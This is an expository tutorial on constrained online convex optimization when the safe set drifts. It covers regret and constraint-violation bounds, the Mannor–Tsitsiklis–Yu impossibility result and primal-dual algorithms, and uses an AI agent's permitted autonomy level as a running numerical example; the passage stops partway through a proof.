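# Guaranteeing constraint satisfaction when the safe set drifts during deployment

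## What does it mean for a safe set to drift, and what is being guaranteed?

Constrained online convex optimization is a branch of learning theory that treats learning as a repeated game. In each round, an algorithm called the *learner* picks an action and only afterward finds out its loss and the limits that applied. The next round need not resemble the last. The aim is to keep two totals small even in the worst case: the performance lost against some benchmark and the amount by which the learner oversteps its limits. *Universal Dynamic Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Constrained Online Convex Optimization* (Supantha and Sinha, 2025) lists AI safety among the applications, along with obstacle avoidance in robotics and advertising markets with budgets.

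The *safe set* is the set of actions that satisfy the current round's limits, and it drifts when it changes between rounds. If the set were fixed, a learner could work out its boundary once and stay inside it. When the set drifts, an action that was safe in one round may be unsafe in the next, and the learner finds out only after taking it.

### The game

Fix a set $X$ of possible actions and a horizon $T$, the total number of rounds. Each round $t$ has three steps:

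1. The learner chooses an action $x_t$ from $X$.
2. The environment reveals a loss function $f_t$ and a constraint function $g_t$.
3. The learner pays the loss $f_t(x_t)$. The action was safe if $g_t(x_t) \le 0$; otherwise $g_t(x_t)$ is the size of the violation.

Most of the difficulty comes from step 1 preceding step 2. Supantha and Sinha even let $f_t$ and $g_t$ depend on the action just taken, as if an adversary had seen $x_t$ before moving the boundary. The adversary is only a proof device. A bound that holds for the worst possible sequence also holds for any sequence that occurs in deployment.

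As a running example, suppose an operator varies how much autonomy an AI agent is allowed. The action $x$ is a number between 0 (the agent asks for approval at every step) and 1 (it never asks). The limit in round $t$ is $c_t$, so $g_t(x) = x - c_t$ and the safe set is everything from 0 to $c_t$. The agent gets more done with more autonomy, so the loss is $f_t(x) = 1 - x$. This example is simplified, since the loss never changes and a single number describes the limit, but it shows why the theory bounds totals over rounds. If the agent picks any $x_t > 0$, the adversary can set $c_t$ just below it. Only $x = 0$ is certain to be safe, and an agent that always plays 0 incurs the maximum loss in every round.

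The theorems need some regularity. Sinha and Vaze (2024), in *Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, state the usual assumptions:

- **Convexity.** A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and a function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between two points on it. A tangent to a convex function lies below the function everywhere, so the slope at the action the learner played carries information about every action it could have played instead.
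- **A Lipschitz constant $G$.** This caps the steepness: moving the action by a distance $d$ changes the loss or the constraint by at most $Gd$. An action slightly outside the safe set therefore counts as a slight violation, which rules out cliff edges.
- **A finite diameter $D$.** No two actions in $X$ lie further apart than this.

In the autonomy example, $G$ and $D$ both equal 1. Sinha and Vaze combine several limits into one by letting $g_t$ be the largest of the individual constraint functions.

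### Regret and online gradient descent

A learner's total loss means little by itself, because some sequences are costly for everybody. Orabona, in the textbook *Online Learning* (2019), makes the point with a guessing game. An opponent picks a number between 0 and 1, the player guesses it and pays the squared error. If the numbers came at random from a fixed distribution, even a player who knew that distribution would pay its variance in each round, so it makes sense to subtract what the best constant guess would have paid. Orabona then drops the randomness and keeps the yardstick. Static regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single action $u$ allowed as *comparator*:

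$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x_t) - \min_{u} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(u).$$

The goal is sublinear regret, meaning regret that grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average gap per round shrinks toward zero.

One strategy is to play the action that would have been best so far. In the guessing game this means guessing the running average, which works very well, with regret at most $4 + 4\ln T$. In other problems the strategy can fail badly. In Orabona's example, actions range from −1 to 1 and the losses are $-0.5x$, then $x$, then $-x$, then $x$ again, and so on. The best action so far alternates between 1 and −1, and the learner's loss is 1 in every round after the first. Always playing 0 would have given a total loss of 0.

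Online gradient descent cures this by moving a little at a time. After each round it takes a step of size $\eta$ in the direction that would have lowered the latest loss. If the step lands outside the permitted set, the algorithm *projects*, which means it moves to the nearest point inside:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_X\big(x_t - \eta \nabla f_t(x_t)\big).$$

The proof takes a few lines. Pick any comparator $u$ and watch the learner's squared distance to it. Projection onto a convex set never increases the distance to a point inside the set, so convexity gives

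$$\|x_{t+1}-u\|^2 \le \|x_t-u\|^2 - 2\eta\,\big(f_t(x_t)-f_t(u)\big) + \eta^2 G^2.$$

Whenever the learner does worse than $u$, the update reduces its squared distance to $u$, up to a small error of at most $\eta^2G^2$. The distance starts at no more than $D$ and cannot fall below zero, so the learner cannot keep doing much worse than $u$. Summing over all rounds bounds the regret by $D^2/(2\eta) + \eta G^2T/2$. The first term grows as the step size $\eta$ shrinks, while the second grows with $\eta$. Setting $\eta = D/(G\sqrt{T})$ balances them and gives a regret bound of $GD\sqrt{T}$.

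Hazan's textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) uses steps that shrink over time, so $T$ need not be known in advance, and obtains a bound of $\tfrac{3}{2}GD\sqrt{T}$. With $G = D = 1$, the bound is 150 after 10,000 rounds (0.015 per round) and 1,500 after a million rounds (0.0015 per round). Hazan also shows that no algorithm can beat the order $GD\sqrt{T}$ in the worst case, even if the losses are drawn at random from one fixed distribution. For that reason, the field treats bounds near the square root of $T$ as the standard of quality.

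The projection step needs a set that the learner already knows. The first difficulty was computing time, because projecting onto a complicated set in every round is slow. *Trading Regret for Efficiency* (Mahdavi, Jin and Yang, 2011) considers limits that are fixed and known in advance, and lets the learner step outside the set provided the limits hold in the long run. It achieves regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ with a total violation of order $T^{3/4}$. The learner in that setting could have obeyed every limit, but breaking some of them saved computation. *Online Convex Optimization with Time-Varying Constraints* (Neely and Yu, 2017) studies limits that the learner sees only after acting. The learner then has no known set to project onto when it chooses, so it cannot rule out violations.

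### Five rounds by hand

Suppose the autonomy limits are 0.6, 0.5, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6. The agent starts at 0.5 and from then on uses the last limit it saw.

| Round | Action $x_t$ | Limit $c_t$ | Loss $1-x_t$ | $g_t(x_t)$ | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | +0.3 | 0.3 |
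| 5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Total | | | 2.3 | −0.1 | 0.4 |

The *cumulative violation* is the sum of the positive parts, $\sum_t \max\{0, g_t(x_t)\}$, and comes to 0.4.

For static regret, the comparator is normally a *common safe action*, one fixed action that satisfies the constraint in every round. Any action up to 0.4 qualifies, and the best is 0.4 itself, with a total loss of 3.0. The agent's static regret is therefore 2.3 − 3.0 = −0.7, which means it did better than the comparator. But 0.4 of that 0.7 came from exceeding its limits, and only 0.3 came from legitimately using rounds with a looser limit. Low regret is therefore evidence of good conduct only when it comes with a bound on violation.

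Dynamic regret uses a comparator whose action may change each round, as long as it is safe in that round. The comparator with the lowest loss plays exactly $c_t$ every time, for a loss of 2.2, so the agent's dynamic regret is 0.1. This comparator moves by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, for a total *path length* of 0.8. Dynamic regret guarantees bound the agent's loss by the comparator's loss plus a term that grows with the path length.

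Supantha and Sinha distinguish two versions of dynamic regret. Worst-case dynamic regret compares the learner with the best safe action in each round, however much that action changes. A universal dynamic regret bound holds for all safe comparator sequences at once. Suppose the limit alternates between 0.4 and 0.8. A comparator that follows every change has a path length of about $0.4T$. The bound's added term is of order $\sqrt{(1+\text{path length})\,T}$, the best possible in general, so here it grows like $T$ and the bound is uninformative. A comparator that stays at 0.4 gives up 0.2 per round on average but never moves, so the bound against it is still informative. A universal guarantee covers both comparators and every other safe sequence, and the learner need not know which one gives the best bound.

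### The common safe action and its margin

Much of the literature assumes that a common safe action exists. This is harmless in the autonomy example, because zero autonomy is always allowed. Many papers also assume that some action satisfies every constraint by a positive margin. This assumption is called Slater's condition, and the margin is the *Slater margin*. In the five rounds above, $x = 0$ stays at least 0.4 below the limit, so the margin is 0.4. Neely and Yu consider the condition natural whenever a system has an all-zero option, such as allocating no power.

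Sinha and Vaze point out that bounds proved using the margin grow in inverse proportion to it, so cutting the margin from 0.4 to 0.04 makes the guarantee ten times weaker. The margin condition also fails for constraint functions that never go below zero, such as one that equals the size of the violation for unsafe actions and zero for safe ones.

There may also be no action that is safe in every round. Suppose the operator sometimes needs the agent to act quickly, so that one round requires $x \le 0.3$ and another requires $x \ge 0.6$. Each round has safe actions, but no single action is safe in both. Static regret then has no comparator, so only dynamic regret still makes sense.

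The comparator must be safe in every round, even though the learner need not be. The best action that obeys the limits on average would be a more natural comparator, but Mannor and colleagues proved in 2009 that no algorithm can compete with it while keeping its own violation sublinear. *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2025) attributes the use of the weaker benchmark to this result.

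### How the limits can move

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Dependent Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Online Convex Optimization*, measure movement by the largest change in the constraint function at any action,

$$\Delta_t = \sup_{x \in X} |g_{t+1}(x) - g_t(x)|.$$

In the autonomy example this is $|c_{t+1} - c_t|$. The *drift rate* $\delta$ is an upper limit on all the $\Delta_t$, and the *constraint variation* $V_g$ is their sum. The five rounds have $\delta = 0.3$ and $V_g = 0.8$. A learner that sees the whole of $g_t$ after each round can compute these numbers, but only in retrospect, and small changes in the past don't limit the size of the next one.

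The agent that copies the last limit is useful for examining different kinds of drift, because after the first round its cumulative violation equals the sum of all the *falls* in the limit.

**Limits that only tighten** are the mildest case. A limit that starts at 1 or lower and never rises can fall by at most 1 in total, so the copying agent's total violation after the first round stays below 1, however long the game lasts. *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier* (2026) applies the same idea to other kinds of drift. It uses the fact that the set of actions satisfying all constraints *so far* can only shrink, even if the limits themselves go up and down. An agent that plays the lowest limit yet seen would have chosen 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 in the five rounds, with a violation of 0.2 instead of 0.4 and a loss of 2.5 instead of 2.3. But after a single round with a limit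 of 0.1, this agent stays at 0.1 or below forever. If the limit then goes back to 0.9, its static regret is very low but its dynamic regret is very high.

**Limits that move slowly** have a small drift rate. Liu and colleagues' example is a solar-powered sensor whose energy budget follows the sun. Slow drift caps the size of each violation but not the total. With $\delta = 0.01$, the copying agent never exceeds the limit by more than 0.01 after the first round, but if the limit rises and falls over 10,000 rounds, the violations can add up to about 50.

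**Limits that jump** stay constant except at a few switching times, as when a data center drops into a low-power mode because the electricity utility asks it to. With $K$ switches, the copying agent breaks the limit at most $K$ times after the first round, but each violation can be nearly as large as the whole range of actions.

The alternating limit of 0.4 and 0.8 fits none of these descriptions. Liu and colleagues put it in a separate class of periodic limits, along with daily traffic cycles. The copying agent oversteps by 0.4 in every second round, for a total of about $0.2T$. An agent that learned the pattern would soon stop overstepping. Yet $V_g$ is the same for both agents and grows in proportion to $T$, so it measures how much the limit moves but is a poor measure of how hard the limit is to satisfy.

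When **limits are drawn at random from a fixed distribution** in each round, Yu, Lee and Lee (2026) explain in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition*, existing work uses a comparator that is harder to match because it need only be safe in expectation. For example, if a fair coin flip sets each round's limit to 0.4 or 0.8, the average limit is 0.6, so this comparator may play 0.6, whereas one that must be safe in every round can play at most 0.4. But an agent that plays 0.6 exceeds the limit by 0.2 in half of all rounds, and its cumulative violation is about $0.1T$. Matching this comparator is therefore a sensible goal only if safe rounds are allowed to offset unsafe ones. It also requires the distribution to stay the same, which is no longer true if an operator changes policy halfway through.

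### How to add up violations

In *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values*, Aggarwal (2026) compares three totals on a sequence of constraint values that alternates between −1 and +1, starting at −1, for an even number of rounds.

The *net violation* is the sum of all the values with their signs, which here is 0. It is the right total when only the final balance matters, as with an annual allowance that is checked only at the end of the year. However, an early surplus can hide a long overrun. For example, five hundred rounds at −1 followed by five hundred at +1 also give 0.

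The *budget violation* is the largest total overspend over any run of consecutive rounds. It is 1 on the alternating sequence and 500 on the sequence with the long overrun. Aggarwal shows that it equals the size of the reserve a system needs if overspending drains the reserve and underspending refills it up to its capacity, as with a battery or a credit line.

The cumulative violation counts every unsafe round and subtracts nothing for safe ones, so it is $T/2$ on the alternating sequence. This is the total to use when later caution cannot undo the harm, for example when an agent deletes a production database.

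Papers use the abbreviation CCV, for cumulative constraint violation, for different totals. Aggarwal uses it for the positive part of the final balance, while Sinha and Vaze use it for the sum of positive parts. A bound of order $\sqrt{T}$ on the second is much stronger than the same bound on the first.

The cumulative total doesn't distinguish many small violations from fewer large ones, a difference that matters for safety. A total of 100 after 10,000 rounds could mean a violation of 0.01 in every round, or 100 violations of size 1 and none in the other rounds. Yuan and Lamperski (2018), in *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints*, therefore square each violation before adding, so the first pattern scores 1 and the second still scores 100. For a fixed constraint, they keep the squared total at order $\sqrt{T}$, and under some smoothness conditions they also cap the violation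 in each round at order $T^{-1/6}$. That cap depends on the limit staying fixed. If the limit can move arbitrarily after the agent acts, an agent at autonomy level 0.7 can exceed it by 0.7 in a single round, however the violations are totaled.

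## Why can no algorithm match the best plan that obeys the limits only on average?

A fixed comparator that must obey the limits only on average can earn far more reward than any single action that is safe in every round, because it can exceed the limits in strict rounds and make up for it with slack in lenient ones. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, proved that no learner can match this comparator in general, using a counterexample with only two actions and one limit.

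### The game

In each round, the learner picks a row and the opponent picks a column. Each entry below lists the learner's reward (the negative of its loss), then the penalty.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, −1 | 1, +1 |
| Row 2 | 0, −1 | −1, −1 |

The learner's goal is a high average reward, but its average penalty must be at most 0 in the long run. Row 1 always gives a higher reward. Its only drawback is the penalty of +1 in column 2.

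This is a simple example of a drifting safe set. Let $x$ be the probability that the learner plays row 1. In column 1, the expected penalty is −1 for every $x$, so every action is safe. In column 2, the expected penalty is $2x - 1$, so only actions with $x \le 1/2$ are safe.

Now suppose the opponent has played column 2 in a fraction $q$ of the rounds. A comparator that plays row 1 with a fixed probability $x$ gets an average reward $r$ and an average penalty $c$ of

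$$r = x - (1-x)\,q, \qquad c = 2xq - 1.$$

Both rise with $x$, so the best comparator takes the largest $x$ that keeps $c \le 0$. That is $x = 1$ if $q$ is at most 1/2, and $x = 1/(2q)$ otherwise. Substituting gives the best reward in hindsight:

$$r^*(q) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 0 \le q \le \tfrac12, \\ \tfrac12 + \tfrac{1}{2q} - q & \text{if } \tfrac12 \le q \le 1. \end{cases}$$

The curve stays at 1 up to $q = 1/2$ and then falls to 0 at $q = 1$. At $q = 1/2$, the comparator plays row 1 in every round. It breaks the limit in half of the rounds, and the slack in the other half fully offsets those violations.

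### The opponent's strategy

The opponent alternates between two phases:

1. Play column 2 for at least one round, and continue until row 1 makes up at most 3/4 of all the learner's choices so far.
2. Play column 1 for as many rounds as phase 1 lasted. Then start again.

Phase 1 always ends if the learner obeys the limit. If the opponent plays column 2 forever, the learner must bring its share of row 1 down to 1/2 to reach an average penalty of 0, and that share passes 3/4 on the way. If the share stays above 3/4, the average penalty is at least 1/2 in the long run.

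At the end of each phase 2, the opponent has played both columns equally often, so $q = 1/2$ and the best reward in hindsight is 1.

To see what the learner has earned by then, let phase 1 end in round $s$ and phase 2 in round $t$. Up to round $s$ the learner has played row 1 at most $3s/4$ times. Even if it plays nothing else during phase 2, its total is at most

$$\tfrac34 s + (t - s) = t - \tfrac14 s \le \tfrac78 t.$$

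The last step holds because phase 2 lasts at most as long as everything before it, so $t \le 2s$. Row 1 gives a reward of 1 and row 2 gives at most 0, so the average reward is at most 7/8. Because the phases repeat forever, the learner's regret reaches at least $t/8$ infinitely often and is therefore not sublinear.

Suppose the learner plays row 1 for 750 rounds and then switches to row 2. In round 1,000, the share of rounds it has spent on row 1 drops to 3/4. By then it has earned 500, and its penalties add up to +500. The opponent now plays column 1 for 1,000 rounds, and the learner earns another 1,000. Its total after 2,000 rounds is 1,500, while the comparator earned 2,000.

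The learner would have matched the comparator by staying with row 1 if the opponent had still switched columns. But this opponent switches only after the learner leaves row 1, and the learner's debt keeps growing for as long as it stays.

The game restricts only the net violation. Since the cumulative violation is never smaller than the net violation, the impossibility applies to both.

### Why the shape of the curve matters

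A simpler opponent plays column 2 throughout the first half of the game and column 1 throughout the second. A learner that keeps its average penalty within the limit at all times can earn $r^*(1) = 0$ per round in the first half and $r^*(0) = 1$ in the second, for an average of 1/2. The comparator only has to keep its average penalty within the limit over the whole game, where $q = 1/2$, so it earns an average of 1.

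This gap exists because the hindsight curve is not convex, since it rises above the straight line between two of its points. If the curve were convex, the average of its values at several points would never be less than its value at the average of those points, so a learner that did well in each stretch of the game would also do well overall.

Without limits, the hindsight curve is always convex because the reward of each fixed action is linear in $q$, and the maximum of linear functions is convex. A limit can break this convexity because the set of permitted actions then also changes with $q$. Mannor and colleagues identify two cases in which the curve stays convex and the learner can attain it. In these cases, the penalty depends either only on the learner's action, as with a fixed limit, or only on the opponent's action, so that the learner's choices don't affect whether it meets the limit.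 When the safe set drifts, the penalty usually depends on both actions.

The learner can still attain the *convex hull* of the curve, which is the highest convex function that never exceeds it. In this game the hull is the straight line $1 - q$, so the learner can guarantee 1/2 at $q = 1/2$.

One strategy that attains the hull uses *calibrated* forecasts of the opponent's next move. Calibrated means that column 2 came up about 30% of the time in the rounds where its forecast was about 30%, and likewise for every other percentage. In each round the learner plays the action that would be best, within the limit, if the forecast were true. Over the rounds with forecast $q_i$, the average penalty then meets the limit and the average reward is about $r^*(q_i)$. The overall reward is a weighted average of these values, so by convexity it is at least the hull's value at the overall $q$.

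For a single limit, Mannor and colleagues prove that no continuous target above the hull is attainable. Their opponent orders the stretches of the game so that extra room under the limit is worth most at the start, before the learner has saved any. This ordering argument works only for one limit. The calibrated strategy was also impractical when they published it, because nobody knew a computationally efficient way to produce calibrated forecasts in general.

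### Why randomly drawn limits escape

Suppose a fair coin picks the column in each round. A learner that always plays row 1 earns 1 per round, and its total penalty follows a random walk. Positive and negative penalties mostly cancel, leaving a total with magnitude of order $\sqrt{T}$, typically about 100 after 10,000 rounds. Long runs of column 2 are extremely unlikely, so every long stretch of the game has nearly the same $q$, and the learner needs to do well at only one point of the curve.

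The same holds whenever the limits come independently from one fixed distribution, even if the losses are adversarial. The expected penalty then depends only on the learner's action, which is one of the two convex cases. Yu and colleagues prove an expected regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ and an expected net violation of order $\sqrt{T}\log T$ against the best action that is safe in expectation, without requiring a Slater margin. As in the earlier coin-flip example, this avoids the impossibility only for net violation.

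### Comparing with an action that is safe in every round

If the limits can drift arbitrarily, the guarantee has to be weaker. Algorithms are usually compared with a single action that is safe in every round. With this benchmark, the algorithms in the next section keep both regret and cumulative violation near $\sqrt{T}$.

The loss in reward can be large. In the game, the best common safe action is $x = 1/2$. It earns 1/2 in column 1 and 0 in column 2, so at $q = 1/2$ it averages 1/4, compared with 1 for the comparator that balances its penalties over the whole game. A learner with no regret may therefore earn only a quarter of what was possible in hindsight, and half of the convex-hull value.

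### Comparing with a plan that balances within every window

*Cautious Regret Minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) uses an intermediate comparator, a fixed action whose constraint values sum to at most zero over every window of $K$ consecutive rounds. Setting $K = 1$ requires the action to be safe in every round, while $K = T$ requires it to meet the limits only on average over all $T$ rounds, which gives the comparator that no algorithm can match.

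Suppose the opponent in the game alternates between 1,000 rounds of column 2 and 1,000 rounds of column 1. Some windows of 100 rounds contain only column 2, so for $K = 100$ the comparator can't go above $x = 1/2$. Every window of 2,000 rounds contains each column 1,000 times, so for $K = 2{,}000$ the comparator can play row 1 in every round. The comparator must offset any excess over the limit within the window, which limits how long the opponent can keep the learner uncertain.

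Their algorithm keeps a running tally of how far it has overstepped. In each round it takes a gradient step on a weighted sum of the latest loss and constraint functions. The weight on the constraint is the tally, and the weight on the loss is a parameter $V$ between $K$ and $T$. This gives

$$\text{regret } O\!\left(\frac{KT}{V} + \sqrt{T}\right), \qquad \text{net violation } O\!\left(\sqrt{VT}\right).$$

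A larger $V$ lowers the regret and raises the violation. Both can be sublinear as long as $K$ grows more slowly than $T$, so the impossibility applies only when the window $K$ is proportional to the horizon $T$.

However, the bounds are weak for long windows. For $T$ equal to one million and $K = 1{,}000$, Liakopoulos and colleagues' choice of $V$ gives a regret of order $T^{3/4}$ and a net violation of order $T^{7/8}$, or about 0.03 and 0.18 per round, ignoring constants.

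Longer windows usually make the comparator stronger, but not always. In Liakopoulos and colleagues' example, an advertiser has a budget of 10 per round, and one unit of advertising costs 10, 0 and 8 in three successive rounds. The largest constant purchase is 1 unit for $K = 1$, 2 units for $K = 2$ and only 5/3 units for $K = 3$, because the full window includes both expensive rounds. In their simulations of online advertising, the comparator for $K = 1$ did up to 85% worse than the one for $K = T$, so low regret against it would have been little evidence of good performance.

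A later version of the idea lets the comparator change its plan from one window to the next. For learners with a budget, *A New Benchmark for Online Learning with Budget-Balancing Constraints* (2025) proves an upper bound on regret of order $T/\sqrt{w} + \sqrt{wT}$ for windows of $w$ rounds, and a matching lower bound, up to logarithmic factors. The bound is lowest at $w = \sqrt{T}$, where it is of order $T^{3/4}$. In part of the lower-bound proof, the value of spending follows an unbiased random walk, so the learner has no reason to prefer spending now to saving, while the comparator picks the better half of each window in hindsight.

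### Settling for a fraction of the optimum

Another option is to keep an ambitious comparator and guarantee only part of its reward. Immorlica, Sankararaman and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks*, study a learner with a fixed budget and compare it with the best fixed probability distribution over actions. The game ends when the budget runs out, so the learner can't exceed the budget and make up for it later, and the guarantee is weakened only in reward.

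In their first example, a learner has a budget of 500 for 1,000 rounds and can either wait or spend 1 in each round. Spending earns 1/2 in each of the first 500 rounds. In the remaining rounds, spending earns either 1 every time or nothing, and the learner doesn't know which.

- If the later rewards are zero, the best plan spends everything in the first half and earns 250.
- If they are 1, the best fixed distribution spends in half of all rounds and earns 375.

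The learner's best compromise is to spend 400 in the first half. It then earns 200 in the first case and 300 in the second, four-fifths of the optimum in each. Spending more early on would make it do worse in the second case, and spending less would make it do worse in the first.

Immorlica and colleagues get a stronger bound by using many phases. The reward for spending rises with each phase and may drop to zero for good after any of them. However the learner divides its budget $B$, the comparator earns about $\tfrac12 \ln(T/B)$ times as much as the learner for some stopping point. For a budget of $T/1000$, the factor is about 3.5. This holds even if the learner sees each round's rewards and costs before it acts. Faster feedback about the current limit would not help, because the learner still would not know what happens in later rounds.

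Their algorithm comes close to this bound. With one resource, it earns at least $1/\ln T$ of the optimum, or about 7% for a million rounds, minus lower-order terms. *Best of Many Worlds Guarantees for Online Learning with Knapsacks* (2022) shows that this fraction need not shrink as $T$ grows if the budget $B$ grows in proportion to $T$. Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues (2022) give the fraction as $B/T$ in *A Unifying Framework for Online Optimization with Long-Term Constraints*. It is one-half in the 1,000-round example, but that example rules out only fractions above four-fifths.

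Castiglioni and colleagues also extend the approach from budgets to general limits that apply over the whole horizon. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, constraint values lie between −1 and 1, and some action or random mixture of actions satisfies every round's limits with a Slater margin $\rho$. Their algorithm then guarantees, with high probability,

$$\text{reward} \ge \frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\,\text{OPT} - \tilde O\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{T}}{\rho}\right), \qquad \text{net violation} \le \tilde O\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{T}}{\rho}\right).$$

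OPT is the total reward of the best fixed mixture that obeys the limits on average, and $\tilde O$ hides logarithmic factors. With the largest possible margin, 1, the guarantee is half of OPT. It falls to 29% of OPT at a margin of 0.4 and to less than 4% at a margin of 0.04.

A short calculation explains the fraction. In any one round, the optimal mixture exceeds the limit by at most 1, while the cautious action stays below it by at least $\rho$. Play the optimal mixture with probability $\rho/(1+\rho)$ and the cautious action otherwise. The expected constraint value in every round is then at most

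$$\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\cdot 1 - \frac{1}{1+\rho}\cdot\rho = 0.$$

This blend is safe in expectation in every round and earns at least the guaranteed fraction. A learner with sublinear regret against the best common safe mixture therefore also gets that fraction, and often more. In the two-by-two game, the margin is 1 and the blend is $x = 1/2$, the same common safe action as before.

Castiglioni and colleagues' algorithm begins in a play phase, in which one learning routine picks actions and a second sets the penalty for violations. If the accumulated violation approaches the most that the remaining rounds could offset, the algorithm enters a recovery phase and ignores rewards from then on. Its main advantage is that it also adapts to easier conditions. When the limits are random, it achieves all of OPT up to a term of order $\sqrt{T}/\rho$, and it needs no advance information that the limits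 are random. Results of this kind are called *best-of-both-worlds* guarantees. If the rewards are random too, the algorithm almost never needs the recovery phase.

The algorithm needs a lower bound on $\rho$. When the limits are random, it can estimate one from about $\sqrt{T}$ rounds of observation. If they drift arbitrarily, early observation can't establish a bound because the margin can shrink later, so the bound has to come from outside the learning process. In the autonomy example, an operator could supply it by promising never to set the limit below 0.4.

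## How can regret and violation both be kept near the square root of time?

If the comparator has to be safe in every round, the counterexample of Mannor and colleagues no longer applies. The methods in this section assume that some action $u$ is safe in every round. They add a penalty to the loss whenever the learner breaks a limit, and run an ordinary online learning algorithm on the sum. Since $u$ never breaks a limit, its penalty is always zero. A learner that does nearly as well as $u$ on the penalized loss therefore can't have broken the limits by much unless doing so greatly reduced its ordinary loss, and most of the work is in handling that case.

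### Why a fixed penalty is not enough

Suppose the learner runs online gradient descent on $f_t + w\,g_t^+$, where $g_t^+ = \max\{0, g_t\}$ is the violation and $w$ is a fixed weight. The penalized loss has a slope of at most $(1+w)G$, so the standard regret bound gives

$$\text{regret} + w \cdot \text{violation} \le (1+w)\,GD\sqrt{T}.$$

Regret can be negative, because a learner that violates the constraints can beat $u$ by as much as $GD$ in every round. If regret were never negative, a weight of $w = 1$ would keep the cumulative violation below $2GD\sqrt{T}$. But a regret of $-GDT$ allows a violation of about $GDT/w$. A larger weight reduces this term but raises the bound on regret. With $w = T^{1/4}$, both bounds are of order $T^{3/4}$. With $w = \sqrt{T}$, the violation is of order $\sqrt{T}$, but the regret bound is of order $T$.

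The alternative is to start with a small weight and raise it only as violations accumulate. For fixed constraints, Mahdavi and colleagues had already framed this as a game in which the learner lowers the penalized loss and a second player raises the weight on any constraint the learner breaks. These methods are called *primal-dual*.

### Neely and Yu: a queue that needs slack

The running tally that Liakopoulos and colleagues adapted comes from Neely and Yu, who call it a *virtual queue*, $Q$. They weight the constraint by $Q$ and the loss by a constant $V$. Slack in the constraint shrinks the queue, but never below zero. Choosing $V$ near $\sqrt{T}$ gives regret and net violation of order $\sqrt{T}$.

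The regret bound needs only a common safe action. The bound on the queue $Q$ also uses the Slater margin $\rho$. Switching to the action that has this margin brings the weighted constraint down to $-\rho Q$ or lower and raises the weighted loss by at most a constant times $V$. Once $Q$ is larger than a constant times $V/\rho$, a cautious action is the better choice, so the queue tends to shrink and stays below order $V/\rho$.

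This makes the guarantee fragile. One term in Neely and Yu's violation bound contains the square of the queue bound, so for small margins the violation bound weakens faster than $1/\rho$. In the autonomy example, a single round with a limit of 0 removes the margin. Replacing $g_t$ with $g_t^+$ also doesn't let the method bound cumulative violation, because $g_t^+$ is never negative and so leaves no margin.

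### Guo and colleagues: a minimum price for violations

In an ordinary primal-dual method, a run of safe rounds can drive the constraint's weight to zero, and the learner then ignores the limit when it next chooses. *Online Convex Optimization with Hard Constraints* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) prevents this by ignoring slack, so that only violations change the weight, and by keeping the weight in round $t$ at or above $\sqrt{t}$. The method also multiplies the violation by slightly more than $\sqrt{t}$, so the penalty for breaking the latest known limit is more than $t$ per unit of violation.

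Their central inequality bounds how much the action in round $t+1$ violates the limit from round $t$. If the constraint is fixed, this is the violation that matters, and its total stays below a constant however long the game lasts. If the limit changes, what matters is how much the round-$t$ action violates the round-$t$ limit, which can differ from the bounded violation by as much as $G$ times the distance the learner moved between the two rounds. The squares of these distances add up to at most order $\sqrt{T}$, so the distances themselves can add up to order $T^{3/4}$, and so can the violation. Regret stays at order $\sqrt{T}$, with no margin needed.

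This is a worst-case bound, and the method can do better. In the autonomy example, the chosen level drops almost immediately to the latest limit whenever it has exceeded that limit, but rises by at most $1/(2\sqrt{t})$ per round. Total falls can't exceed total rises by more than the starting level, so the violation is of order $\sqrt{T}$.

Guo and colleagues left open whether any algorithm could keep violation below $T^{3/4}$ without a margin while keeping regret at $\sqrt{T}$. Liakopoulos and colleagues had suspected that Neely and Yu's better violation bound depended on the margin. Sinha and Vaze showed in 2024 that the margin is unnecessary. Their algorithm also needs less computation, since it takes one gradient step and one projection onto the known set $X$ per round, whereas Guo and colleagues' algorithm solves a separate convex optimization problem each round.

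### The regret decomposition

We first divide every loss and constraint function by $2GD$. Their slopes are then at most $1/(2D)$, and no function changes by more than 1/2 across $X$. We multiply the final bounds by $2GD$ to return to the original units. Until then, $f_t$ and $g_t$ are the scaled functions, and regret is measured with the scaled losses.

Let $Q_t$ be the running violation,

$$Q_t = Q_{t-1} + g_t^+(x_t), \qquad Q_0 = 0.$$

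Choose a *potential* $\Phi$, a convex function that never decreases on the nonnegative numbers and has $\Phi(0) = 0$. It converts the running violation into a cost that rises ever more steeply. The surrogate loss for round $t$ is

$$\hat f_t(x) = V f_t(x) + \Phi'(Q_t)\, g_t^+(x).$$

The weight on the constraint is the slope of the potential at the current violation. The learner can compute this weight after round $t$, once it has seen $f_t$ and $g_t$, and needs the surrogate only to choose $x_{t+1}$.

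A convex function rises between two points by at most its slope at the upper point times the distance. Therefore

$$\Phi(Q_t) - \Phi(Q_{t-1}) \le \Phi'(Q_t)\,(Q_t - Q_{t-1}) = \Phi'(Q_t)\, g_t^+(x_t).$$

The right-hand side is the penalty that the learner pays in round $t$. The comparator's penalty is zero because $g_t^+(u) = 0$. Adding $V(f_t(x_t) - f_t(u))$ to both sides gives

$$\Phi(Q_t) - \Phi(Q_{t-1}) + V\big(f_t(x_t) - f_t(u)\big) \le \hat f_t(x_t) - \hat f_t(u).$$

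When these inequalities are summed over all rounds, the potentials cancel except for the last:

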